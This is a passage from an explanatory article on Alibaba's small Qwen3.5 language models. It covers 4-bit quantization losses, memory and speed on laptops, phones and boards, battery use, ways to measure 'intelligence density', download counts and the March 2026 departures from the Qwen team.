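| Two vocabulary tables | 2.0 billion | 4.1 GB | 4.1 GB |
| Vision encoder and extra prediction layer | 0.7 billion | 1.4 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Total | 9.6 billion | 19.3 GB | 11.4 GB |

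The uncompressed parts alone take 8.7 GB, so a 6 GB file must compress most of them too. Intermediate sizes are also possible. davidyu-nv's *Qwen3.5-9B-NVFP4-W4A16* reached 8.4 GB by storing most of the DeltaNet weights at 8 bits and the output table at 4.

According to *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026), the usual worry about compressing DeltaNet layers is that they carry their memory from one token to the next, so small rounding errors could build up over a long text. The worry is greatest for the parameters that control how much a layer forgets and writes. The researchers tested this on Qwen3.8-27B, a later model that also has three DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer. They compressed all 496 of its linear layers to 4 bits, including those parameters, and the result matched the 16-bit model on six sets of accuracy tests to within the variation between runs.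 Red Hat's caution therefore looks unnecessary, though a 27B model may tolerate rounding better than a 9B.

### The 9B on a computer with 8 GB

The KV cache needs memory in addition to the weights. In the 9B model it takes 32 KiB per token at 16 bits, so total memory use depends heavily on the length of the text.

| | 4,096 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 6.0 GB | 6.0 GB |
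| KV cache | 0.1 GB | 4.3 GB |
| Total, with the small DeltaNet memory | 6.2 GB | 10.3 GB |

With a short text, the 9B model fits on an 8 GB machine but leaves only 1.8 GB for everything else. That is very little for an operating system and a web browser, so the user would have to close most other programs.

The 9B does not fit in memory with the 128,000 or so tokens that Alibaba advises for thinking. Storing the cache at 8 bits halves its size, but the total is still 8.2 GB. If the computer reads the rest from its drive, the model becomes extremely slow, because a drive that delivers 3 GB per second takes two thirds of a second to supply 2 GB, and the program may need that data again for every token.

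Limiting the 9B to a window of 32,768 tokens reduces its cache to 1.1 GB and the total to 7.1 GB, which still leaves too little spare memory on an 8 GB machine. The 4B is a better choice there. Its cache is as large as the 9B's, but its weights take only 3 GB, so the full 131,072 tokens need 7.3 GB, or 5.2 GB with an 8-bit cache. On a 16 GB machine, the 9B fits even with the long window.

A shorter context saves memory, but Unsloth lists a context length set too low as a possible cause of gibberish output. Its other suggested fix is to store the cache in bf16, the 16-bit number format that Alibaba uses for the weights.

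### How much accuracy the models lose

Red Hat tested its 4-bit version of the 9B against the original, with a limit of 65,536 tokens per answer. It also made an 8-bit version, which takes 14 GB, and ran the same tests on it. It ran AIME 2025 eight times and the other tests three times. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong school students, with 30 problems that have whole-number answers. The model card for the 8-bit version is also available in a copy by spotapovadm, *Qwen3.5-9B-quantized.w8a8*.

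| Test | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (school mathematics) | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.4 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| IFEval, strict scoring by prompt | 89.5 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| MATH-500 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 83.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.2 | 82.3 | 77.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 68.8 |

At 8 bits, no score changes by more than 0.4 points. At 4 bits, the model loses little or nothing on four of the tests, but it solves an average of five fewer of the 30 AIME problems. Random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain a drop of 16.6 points over 240 attempts. But 30 problems is a small sample, so the loss on another contest could be quite different.

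The small loss on MATH-500 is not very reassuring. The original 9B scores about the same on MATH-500 as on AIME, although MATH-500 is much easier. The grading software probably marked some correct answers wrong, which would hide part of any loss.

AIME scores may fall more because the problems need longer reasoning, which leaves more chances for a small error to ruin the answer. Suppose the original model makes such an error in 0.5 percent of stretches of 1,000 tokens and the compressed one in 1.5 percent. After 1,000 tokens, 99.5 and 98.5 percent of the attempts are still free of these errors. After 20,000 tokens, 90 and 74 percent are. The compressed model might also get stuck in loops more often and run out of tokens, but Red Hat does not report how many answers finished.

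Two other 4-bit versions of the 9B give conflicting results on GPQA Diamond. AlphaOxO's *Qwen3.5-9B-NVFP4A16* reports a fall from 82.3 to 76.8 percent, or 11 fewer correct answers out of 198. apolo13x's *Qwen3.5-9B-quantized.w4a16* reports a rise from 78.8 to 80.3 percent, or three more correct answers, which is surely due to chance.

The sample texts could explain the difference. Half of the samples used for apolo13x's version were reasoning examples. Red Hat's script used only the questions from Open-Platypus, a dataset focused mainly on science and logic, and AlphaOxO used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Neither Red Hat's nor AlphaOxO's samples include long reasoning like the 9B's own, so rounding errors that matter only in such reasoning would be hard to correct. This is a guess based on only three versions, and apolo13x's card has no AIME result to test it.

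The 4B seems to behave similarly. RedHatAI's *Qwen3.5-4B-quantized.w8a8* lists a fall from 79.3 to 79.0 on MMLU-Pro and from 88.3 to 87.7 on IFEval at 8 bits. *Qwen3.5 4B AWQ*, the card for a 4-bit version of about 5 GB that also compresses the DeltaNet layers, gives these results:

| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 67.0 |
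| Winogrande | 68.5 | 67.5 |

Each test had only 200 questions, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The software also scored the model by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, so the tests did not measure long reasoning, where the 9B lost the most.

The 6 GB files that most laptop users would choose are harder to judge, because they compress more of the model than Red Hat did. An outside tester ran Unsloth's version of the 397B flagship on a mixed set of 750 prompts, and it scored 80.5 percent at 4 bits and 80.7 at 3 bits, compared with 81.3 for the original. Large models tend to lose less from quantization than small ones, so the result may not apply to the 9B. One user complained on the discussion page for Unsloth's 9B files that the 9B at 4 bits had trouble using tools in a coding program, while the 4B at 8 bits worked flawlessly.

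The 4B at 8 bits takes about 5 GB and the 9B at 4 bits takes about 6 GB, so a user with room for both could reasonably choose either. The 9B is slightly better on knowledge questions, as Red Hat's 4-bit version scores 81.7 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 79.0 for the 4B at 8 bits. For long reasoning or tool use, both are worth trying.

### Why memory speed limits writing speed

For a single user, fetching the weights from memory for each new token takes longer than the arithmetic. This gives a simple upper limit:

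tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is how much data the memory can deliver per second. Apple's first M1 laptops have about 68 GB/s. The 9B at 4 bits takes 6 GB, all of which must be read for each token, so such a laptop can generate at most 68 / 6 ≈ 11 tokens per second. That is fine for a direct answer, since most people read at about half that speed. But if the model first generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits about half an hour even at that speed.

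The limit is slightly too low, because the 9B doesn't use all its parameters for every token of text. But real programs never use the full bandwidth, and they also have to read the KV cache. With 131,072 tokens in the cache, each new token requires reading 10.3 GB instead of 6 GB, and the limit falls to 6.6 tokens per second.

By the same calculation, quantization makes a model faster as well as smaller. The 35B-A3B is appealing on machines with more memory because it reads only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it should generate text faster than the 9B. Unsloth says it needs 22 GB of memory with 4-bit weights.

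When a model reads a prompt, the program already has all the tokens, so it can fetch a layer's weights once and apply them to hundreds of tokens. The processor's arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck. In a test of the four models on a server without a graphics processor, bkataru's *Qwen 3.5 Small Series Showcase* found that eight processor threads were best for writing but sixteen were best for reading. This fits the explanation, because extra threads add arithmetic capacity but don't make the memory faster.

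### Measured speeds

In *Qwen3.5-2B for RK3588 NPU*, Qengineering reports its measurements of all four sizes on a Rock 5C, a cheap single-board computer with a Rockchip processor. The language models used 8-bit weights and ran on the chip's neural processing unit (NPU), which is designed for neural-network arithmetic. If memory bandwidth limits speed, memory use multiplied by speed should be about the same for every model.

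| Model | Memory in use | Tokens written per second | Memory × speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1.3 GB | 21.6 | 28 GB/s |
| 2B | 2.9 GB | 11.0 | 32 GB/s |
| 4B | 5.4 GB | 5.2 | 28 GB/s |
| 9B | 9.2 GB | 3.2 | 29 GB/s |

The rule works well here across a sevenfold range of sizes, though the memory figures include the vision encoder, so the last column slightly overstates the data read per second. The board runs the 4B at about reading speed, which is fast enough for simple conversation, but it is poorly suited to thinking mode. This version limits the cache to 16,384 tokens, and the 9B would need 85 minutes to write that many.

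Loading is slow too. The 9B takes 97 seconds every time, while the 4B takes 53 seconds the first time and 6 seconds after that. The 9B probably doesn't load faster after the first time because the board doesn't have enough memory to keep its file ready for the next start.

Results on Macs and iPhones come from four separate sources, mostly developers' own pages:

- *Qwen3.5-9B-oQ4e-mtp*, the card for a 4-bit version of the 9B, gives results for an M5 MacBook Air running oMLX, a program based on Apple's MLX. The test had a prompt of 1,024 tokens and an answer of 128, with thinking off and multi-token prediction on.
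- oMLX's community benchmark page has a result for the 4B on an M3 Mac, also with a context of 1,024 tokens. It doesn't give the number of bits, but the low memory use points to about 4.
- Majima, in *On-device LLM on iPhone*, ran the 2B at about 4 bits in three programs on an iPhone 17 Pro. Each figure is the median of three short chats, with answers of 128 tokens.
- A developer's Hugging Face page for a version of the 4B for ExecuTorch, a program for running models on phones and other devices, gives speeds for the 4B on a Mac and for the 0.8B on an iPhone 17 Pro. The developer measured the 0.8B on an earlier build, before turning on a setting for attention with a KV cache.

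| Device | Model | Program | Tokens read per second | Tokens written per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 MacBook Air, 32 GB | 9B | oMLX | 643 | 43.5 | 6.0 GB |
| M3 Mac, 16 GB | 4B | oMLX | 335 | 30.8 | 3.9 GB |
| Mac, model not given | 4B | ExecuTorch | – | 19.1 | – |
| iPhone 17 Pro | 2B | MLX | – | 61.2 | 1.3 GB |
| iPhone 17 Pro | 2B | llama.cpp | – | 39.1 | 1.5 GB |
| iPhone 17 Pro | 2B | Core ML | – | 27.9 | 0.2 GB |
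| iPhone 17 Pro | 0.8B | ExecuTorch | – | 10.5 | – |

The M5 MacBook Air generated 43.5 tokens per second with the 9B at 4 bits. Apple gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 153 GB/s, which would allow only about 25 to 30. Multi-token prediction explains the difference, because it can produce several tokens from one pass through the weights. The developer calls it a "key speed improvement". At 43.5 tokens per second, 20,000 reasoning tokens would take just under eight minutes.

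Compressed copies of the model may lose this advantage. In *Qwen3.5-9B-quantized.w4a16*, the developer confamnode repeated Red Hat's recipe in July and warned that the standard procedure omits the extra prediction layer unless a step is added.

The M3 has 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which limits a model with 3 GB of weights to about 33 tokens per second. The 4B came close to that limit, at 30.8. When the context grew from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, its speed fell by 4 percent, to 29.5. The larger cache adds 0.1 GB to the roughly 3 GB read for each token, so the rule predicts a drop of about 3 percent. Prompt reading slowed more, from 335 to 297 tokens per second. At that speed, the 4B takes over half a minute to read a 10,000-token report before it can begin its answer.

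On iPhones, speed depended heavily on the program running the model, and some programs ran far below the limit set by memory bandwidth. With the same model on the same phone, MLX generated text more than twice as fast as Core ML. The 0.8B model in ExecuTorch ran at about a sixth of the speed of the 2B model in MLX, though it is less than half the size.

In Cersosimo's one-letter test, Qwen3.5-2B took nearly three times as long per answer as an older Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. With such short answers, most of the time goes into reading the prompt and starting up. The library's slow substitute code for DeltaNet could be the cause, but Cersosimo doesn't investigate this.

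### Differences between the local programs

For most people, the choice of program depends on their device. llama.cpp runs on almost any device, including Windows PCs without a graphics card. Ollama and LM Studio are easier to install and use. MLX is designed for Apple's chips and was the fastest option for the 2B on the iPhone. MLX has separate packages for text-only models and for models that take images, so an app built on the text-only package can't use Qwen3.5's vision.

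In the thread *Unable to use with ollama*, a user got an error when loading Unsloth's 8-bit version of the 9B in Ollama, and others recommended llama.cpp or LM Studio instead. Files in this format keep the vision encoder separate from the language model, which Ollama probably could not handle at the time. People were already running the 4B in Ollama, so the fault did not affect every package.

On the Rock 5C, the vision encoder shrinks every image to 448 by 448 pixels, so the model receives only 196 tokens for the whole image. That is enough to describe a photo but not to read a page of small print.

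The programs' thinking controls differ mainly in convenience. llama.cpp users set thinking with an option when they start the program. In LM Studio, users must add a settings file before the thinking button appears for Unsloth's versions, while Unsloth's own desktop program has the button from the start.

A web browser can also run a model through WebGPU, an interface that gives web pages access to the graphics processor. The page has to download the weights first, so the 0.8B model, at about half a gigabyte, is the most practical size.

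Core ML's peak memory on the iPhone was 0.2 GB, although the 2B's weights alone take about 1.3 GB at 4 bits. Majima, who wrote the Core ML software in the test, says it loads the weights and cache in chunks onto Apple's Neural Engine. The phone may not count all of that memory as the app's. The approach could still suit an app that has to run alongside others, if its users can accept slower answers and a long first launch.

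### Battery use and heat

Each answer in Majima's tests took two to five seconds to generate, which is too short to heat a phone much. Phones slow their processors when they get hot, so the speeds he measured may not last through several minutes of reasoning.

The best detailed energy figures come from a related model. *MedPsy* (2026) tests a medical model built on an older 4B Qwen model on a OnePlus 13, a high-end Android phone. The test used three medical exam questions and ran the model in llama.cpp with 4-bit weights and 20 layers on the graphics processor. The phone generated 6.63 tokens per second and took 15 seconds to begin. A typical answer of 422 tokens took 105 seconds and used 508 joules.

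The OnePlus 13's 6,000 mAh battery holds roughly 80,000 joules, so one answer uses about 0.6 percent of it. At the same 1.2 joules per token, 20,000 reasoning tokens would take 50 minutes and use about 30 percent of the battery. The new 4B is similar in size and would probably use similar energy, although this is a rough estimate based on three questions on one phone.

Shortening a model's reasoning reduces its energy use almost in proportion. On a laptop with Apple's M5 Pro chip, the medical model generated 738 tokens and used 232 joules per answer, while the older Qwen model it was built on generated 2,727 tokens and used 917 joules. Both ran at nearly the same speed, so nearly all the saving came from generating fewer tokens. When Qwen3.5 runs on battery power, turning thinking off is likely to matter more than which program runs it.

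### Whether the 9B runs on a phone

The 9B model can fit on some phones when quantized to 4 bits. The iPhone 17 Pro and many high-end Android phones have 12 GB of memory, though the operating system doesn't let one app use all of it. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) tested models from 0.5B to 9B on a flagship phone, using only its CPU. All worked without crashing or running out of memory, but only those up to about 3B were fast enough for live use. The researchers judged the larger dense models unsuitable for a real-time assistant because of their delays and energy use.

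The bandwidth rule gives similar results for Qwen3.5. Majima's fastest result, 61.2 tokens per second with at most 1.3 GB in memory, implies that the iPhone 17 Pro read somewhat less than 80 GB per second. At that rate, the 9B, which takes up 6 GB, could write at most about 13 tokens per second while the phone is cool. On the OnePlus 13, a model twice the size of the medical 4B would write about 3 tokens per second with the same settings. Either speed might be enough for a short direct answer, but not for the long reasoning the 9B used to get its best benchmark scores.

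Smaller models are more realistic for phones. *BECoach-Qwen3.5-4B-4bit-mlx*, by the coaching-app developer apexlearn, lists the iPhone 15 Pro and 16 Pro, which have 8 GB of memory, as suitable for a 4-bit version of the 4B model. It warns that phones with 6 GB may run short.

Some publicity for "Qwen 3.5 on an iPhone" does not distinguish between the model sizes. Lifeboat Foundation's *Alibaba’s Qwen 3* describes a demonstration on an iPhone 17 Pro in airplane mode and adds that the model reportedly outperforms others up to four times larger. The phone was running the 2B at 6 bits. The headlines about gpt-oss-120B refer to the 9B, which scores twice as high as the 2B on Artificial Analysis's index.

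## Elon Musk's phrase "intelligence density" and ways to measure it

On March 2, Elon Musk replied to Qwen's announcement on X with "Impressive intelligence density", as the business news site KrASIA (2026) reports. Junyang Lin, Qwen's technical lead, thanked him, according to Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk praises Qianwen's new model intelligent density* (2026). Lin announced his resignation shortly afterward.

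Musk owns X, and his AI company xAI makes the Grok models, which compete with Qwen. His praise for a competitor made news, but he did not define "intelligence density" or cite a test. Wallstreetcn linked the phrase to the comparison with gpt-oss-120B, which his post did not mention.

Musk has used the phrase elsewhere. The website TeslaMagz quotes him as saying that AI is "off by two orders of magnitude" in intelligence density per gigabyte, where gigabytes measure the AI's file size. R&D World reports that he has also claimed a higher density per gigabyte than competitors. He probably meant ability relative to size here too, but that leaves open how to measure either.

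### Score per billion parameters

The simplest measure divides a model's score on the Intelligence Index by its size. The last column below uses the approximate size of the weights at 4 bits, on the assumption that compression does not lower the score.

| Model | Index score | Points per billion parameters | Points per gigabyte at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 6.8 | 9 |
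| Qwen3.5-2B | 16 | 8.0 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9 | 11.3 | 18 |

By both measures, the 0.8B is the densest model, about three times as dense as the 9B, even though it is the weakest. The ratio is misleading because scores do not grow in proportion to size. Going from the 0.8B to the 2B adds 1.2 billion parameters and 7 points, while going from the 4B to the 9B adds 5 billion parameters and only 5 points. Because of these diminishing returns, a larger model gets a lower ratio even if its developer trained it just as well.

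Dividing a benchmark score by parameter count can rank a program that only guesses above a capable model. A program with a thousand parameters that guesses at random would get about 25 percent on GPQA Diamond, or 25 million points per billion parameters, while the 9B model gets about 9 points per billion.

The ratio of score to parameter count is reliable only for comparing models of the same size, and the scores alone are enough for that. For example, Qwen3.5-4B outscores the older Qwen3-4B-2507, which is a clear gain in ability per parameter.

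Dividing by gigabytes instead of parameters also changes comparisons between companies. The 9B and gpt-oss-120B score about the same on GPQA Diamond, so the 9B's score per parameter is about 13 times as high. Its score per gigabyte of published weights is only 3.4 times as high, because OpenAI's files are already compressed.

### Capability density and the Densing law

A better method asks how large a standard model would have to be to get the same score. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, call the result capability density:

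ρ = N̂(S) / N

N is the model's actual number of parameters, S is its score, and N̂(S) is its effective size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to get that score. If a 9B model gets the same score as an 18B reference model, its density is 2. The random guesser would have an effective size near zero, so it no longer ranks highest.

The difficulty is finding the effective size without training reference models of every size. Xiao and colleagues trained models at six sizes, from 5 million to 830 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured how badly each one predicted worked solutions to the test questions, most of which GPT-4o had written, and fitted a curve to the results:

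L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers chose a, b, α and β to fit the data. Under this formula, the error shrinks as the model or its training data grows, but each further increase helps less.

Models this small do little better than guess on the tests, so the researchers connected loss to scores using larger ones, the finished models and training checkpoints of the MiniCPM-3 series. They fit an S-shaped curve that starts near the score for guessing and levels off near the maximum. To find a model's effective size, they worked backwards from its score to a loss, then from the loss to N, with D fixed at 1 trillion tokens.

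Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while Google's Gemma 2 9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The highest density achieved by each date followed a steady exponential trend:

ln ρ_max = At + B

With t in days, A is about 0.007, so the maximum density doubles every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or about 3.3 months. The researchers call this trend the Densing law. In one of their examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral 7B, matched it with about 35 percent of the parameters. A later journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

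The law describes the densest base models of their time, so it is a poor fit for the headline comparison between the 9B and gpt-oss-120B, a post-trained mixture-of-experts model that may never have been among the densest. If the law did apply, the seven months between the two releases would allow two doublings, and a model of about 29 billion parameters should have been able to match gpt-oss-120B by March 2026. The 9B is much smaller than that, but it doesn't match gpt-oss-120B on every kind of task.

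### Objections to the Densing law

The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens. This matters a great deal for Qwen3.5 because Alibaba trained its models on far more data, and longer training raises a model's density even if nothing else about it improves. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to more and better data, noting that Llama 1 had 1.4 trillion training tokens and Llama 3 had 15 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers writing on the forum LessWrong, ask whether the law might simply reflect the increasing computation used to train small models. Someone who downloads the 9B benefits either way, since Alibaba has already paid for the training.

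Benjamin and Lawrence also object that the reference models are tiny and built in-house, and that the analysis does not control for obvious confounding factors. The largest reference model has 0.8 billion parameters, so an effective size of 18 billion rests on a long extrapolation. The formula also limits how well a reference model can perform, because with D fixed, the error cannot fall below bD^(−β), however large the model. If a strong modern model's score implies a lower error, no reference model could match it, and the modern model's density is undefined.

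Contaminated benchmarks are another weakness, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has seen the test questions scores higher and therefore gets a larger effective size.

Neither version of the study includes Qwen3.5. The study covers only base models, because post-training adds too many other influences on the score. Post-training probably brought most of the small Qwen3.5 models' improvement, so the method would miss much of what impressed people about them.

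### How densely the models store facts

One later study does estimate effective sizes for Qwen3.5, but only for factual recall. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from the capital of Norway to the research field of little-known computer scientists. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them. After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models:

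accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. The 9B scores 44.1 percent, and (0.441 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 1.25, so its effective size is 10^1.25, or about 18 billion parameters. Li tested the 0.8B and Llama 3 8B without thinking and the other models in the table with it.

| Model | Correct | Effective size | Effective / actual size |
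|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 14.1% | 0.23 billion | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.1% | 18 billion | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.8% | 55 billion | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 64.7% | 356 billion | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2% | 14 billion | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.8% | 17 billion | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 56.4% | 106 billion | 0.9 |

The 9B's ratio of 2.0 has an error margin of a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so the model's effective size could be anywhere from 6 to 57 billion parameters, a range that includes its actual size. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, does as well for its size. The 0.8B's ratio is low enough to fall just outside the margin, which may be partly because its vocabulary table takes up about a third of its parameters.

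The 9B ties with gpt-oss-120B on GPQA Diamond but trails it by 12 points here. On questions of middling obscurity, the fourth of seven levels, gpt-oss-120B answers 63 percent correctly and the 9B answers 28 percent. The 9B may reason about science questions as well as the larger model, but it stores far fewer facts.

Li found the same split across the field. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the Densing law applied to stored facts, the rise would have been about 1.29 points a month. In a set of 30 models, however, GPQA Diamond scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have evidently learned to get more reasoning but not more factual knowledge out of each parameter.

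Benjamin and Lawrence found serious faults in an earlier version of this study. They flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, and the code used a scoring rule that the paper said it did not use, which raised small models' scores. Li has since switched to a plain percentage of correct answers, so that rule no longer applies. The finding of no progress over time held up in every check they ran. However, they reject Li's claim to have falsified the Densing law, because the law was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts. That seems right, since only one of the law's five benchmarks mainly tests knowledge, and even that one is multiple choice.

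### Computation per task

Measures based on size ignore how much a model writes before it answers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that for reasoning models, density should eventually compare amounts of computation instead of numbers of parameters. Nobody needs a reference model to make a rough start on this. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so

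operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × output tokens

The table applies this to one run of the Intelligence Index in thinking mode, with token counts from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Active parameters | Output tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 98 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 260 million | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 86 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |
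| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 240 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 390 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 230 million | 0.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The 9B needs about half as much computation per token as the flagship, but it writes three times as many tokens, so it uses about 1.6 times as much computation for the same set of tasks. It uses only about 12 percent less than the 27B, which has three times as many parameters. The 4B uses about a third less than the flagship.

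These figures are rough. The 9B uses only about 8 billion parameters for each token, which would lower its total to 4.2 × 10¹⁸. But the formula also leaves out the work of comparing each new token with all the earlier ones in the full-attention layers. For the 9B, this takes about 131,000 operations per earlier token, so after 32,768 tokens it adds 4.3 billion operations to the formula's 18 billion, or almost a quarter. The larger models do this extra work too, in amounts that depend on their dimensions and the length of each answer.

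The formula also leaves out the computation needed to read prompts. Reading a hundred questions with 100,000 tokens of documents each, as in the long-document test AA-LCR, would add 0.18 × 10¹⁸ operations for the 9B and 0.34 × 10¹⁸ for the flagship. Agent tasks could add more, because the model keeps receiving new output from its tools.

A count of operations doesn't measure waiting time or electricity bills, which depend on the hardware and how many users share it. It also leaves out training. Wrong answers count the same as right ones, and loops that run to the token limit count the same as useful reasoning. A model that looped less would score better on this measure without being smaller.

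### Memory as the main saving

The difference in memory is too large for such corrections to matter. The flagship's published files are about 42 times as large as the 9B's, and the model is too large for a laptop even when compressed. Willison lists compressed versions by Unsloth that range from 462 GB to 94.2 GB. The smallest stores the weights at about 1 bit each and is still more than 15 times the size of the 9B at 4 bits.

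The small models therefore compare best when "intelligence density" means ability per gigabyte, as Musk has used it elsewhere, provided that "ability" means reasoning and not stored facts. They let people run a fairly capable model on a machine that could not hold a large one. Whether they also save computation depends mostly on how much reasoning text they generate before answering. For a direct answer of the same length, the 9B needs about half as much arithmetic as the flagship.

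## Use of the models, changes in the team and later Qwen models

Hugging Face recorded millions of downloads of the 4B and 9B by the end of May 2026, and seven companies were still selling access to the 9B in November. Two days after the release, the Qwen team lost its technical lead and its head of post-training. Alibaba has since published several open-weight models but does not appear to have replaced the small Qwen3.5 models.

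### Downloads and derived models

| As of (2026) | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Downloads of the 9B from Hugging Face | 6.5 million |
| April 23 | Downloads of the Qwen3.5 family through LM Studio | 2.5 million |
| May 29 | Downloads of the 4B from Hugging Face | 8.6 million |
| May 30 | Quantized versions of the 0.8B on Hugging Face | 109 |
| August 6 | Quantized versions of the 0.8B on Hugging Face | 191 |
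| August 23 | Downloads of the 9B base model in one month | 430,144 |

The download figures for the post-trained models come from Tech for Dev's *Qwen Qwen3.5 9B* and *Qwen Qwen3.5 4B*, on a website that copies Hugging Face's counters. The site labels them "all-time", but they may be monthly, because the counter Hugging Face normally displays covers only the last 30 days. The base model's figure, from Qwen's own page, is definitely monthly. LM Studio counts downloads through its own program and doesn't separate the small models from the larger ones.

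Hugging Face's download counts don't show how many people use a model. The site counts requests for one small file, usually the configuration file, so that a model split into four weight files doesn't count four times. A company that tests its software on a fresh rented machine a hundred times a day adds a hundred downloads a day, while an office that copies one download to a hundred laptops adds only one. The count also excludes downloads from ModelScope, and compressed versions are counted separately. Most laptop users would choose a compressed version, so the figures for Alibaba's original files probably reflect developers and automated systems more than people chatting at home.

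The 4B had more downloads than the 9B but fewer likes, which require a click from a registered user. The 4B had 574 likes when it had 8.6 million downloads, while the 9B had about 1,300 likes and 6.5 million downloads.

The number of derived models is also easy to misread. The count of 109 quantized versions appears on the page for ONNX Community's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-Text-ONNX*, a text-only version of the 0.8B in a format that many programs can run. The later count of 191 appears on the page for barflyman's duplicate of that version, which has the same name. The duplicate is included in the 191, although it has an empty description and had five downloads in the previous month. The count also leaves out fine-tuned versions.

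Press reports often cite much larger totals for the whole Qwen series. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) gives 700 million downloads on Hugging Face and more than 180,000 fine-tuned derivatives. Those figures are from January, before Alibaba released any Qwen3.5 model.

### Documented uses

Companies still host the 9B, which is the clearest sign of continued commercial use. *Qwen3.5-9B API Pricing & Speed*, a page on the comparison site ModelIndex.ai, listed seven providers on November 1. The cheapest, PrimeIntellect, charged $0.017 per million input tokens and $0.025 per million output tokens, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning would cost a twentieth of a cent. DeepInfra charged $0.10 and $0.15, and generated 32 tokens per second. The same reasoning takes over ten minutes at that speed, so the model can still be slow when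 rented.

Other developers have adapted the models to particular devices. In June, Mirai, which makes software for running models on Apple's chips, published a compressed version of the 9B model. Mirai rounded the weights and then trained the compressed model to imitate the original's outputs, which can recover some of the accuracy lost to rounding.

A volunteer converted the 0.8B for LiteRT, Google's software for running models on phones and other devices. According to its Hugging Face page, the conversion leaves out the vision encoder and the extra prediction layer, and stores the large matrices at 8 bits. The volunteer kept two parts of the DeltaNet layers at higher precision: the memory update and the step that blends each token with the ones before it. Compressing the blending step to 8 bits had measurably reduced quality. A later 27B model was found to keep its accuracy with all its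 linear layers at 4 bits, but the blending step is not one of those layers.

In research, the small models mostly serve as cheap starting points for training experiments, such as the WinDOM and Sci-CoE projects.

### Correcting or withdrawing the weights

Users have also published versions with the models' refusals trained away. Alibaba cannot recall these versions or any others. A user called yvfu keeps a complete copy of the 9B on Hugging Face, including Qwen's model card. If Alibaba deleted its page, that copy would stay online unless Hugging Face removed it too, and copies on private drives would work regardless.

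Correcting an open-weight model is nearly as difficult. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, but Alibaba would have to publish new files and rely on users to download them. Anyone who had fine-tuned or compressed the old files would have to repeat that work.

At the end of April, Qwen's folder for the 9B still contained the weight files from the original upload, so researchers could repeat an experiment from March on exactly the same model.

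### The resignations

Lin announced his departure on X at 12:11 a.m. Beijing time on March 4, when it was still March 3 in Europe and America. His post, quoted in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026), gave no reason and read "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen."

Yu Bowen, who led post-training, resigned the same day, according to Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). Li Kaixin, a core contributor to Qwen3.5, also announced he was leaving, and several younger researchers reportedly resigned. According to Caixin, Hui Binyuan, who worked on Qwen's coding models, had already left in January, though some accounts include him among these departures.

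Alibaba's account comes mainly from a staff meeting on March 4 at Tongyi Lab, the unit that includes the Qwen team. The fullest report of the meeting is Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English version of an article by the Chinese news site 36Kr. Executives acknowledged that they were restructuring the team, but called this an expansion and denied that internal politics was involved. Jiang Fang, the group's chief people officer, admitted that they had communicated the changes poorly. Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, said the team had long worked with limited resources. These remarks come from reporters' accounts of an internal meeting, so they are less reliable than a signed statement.

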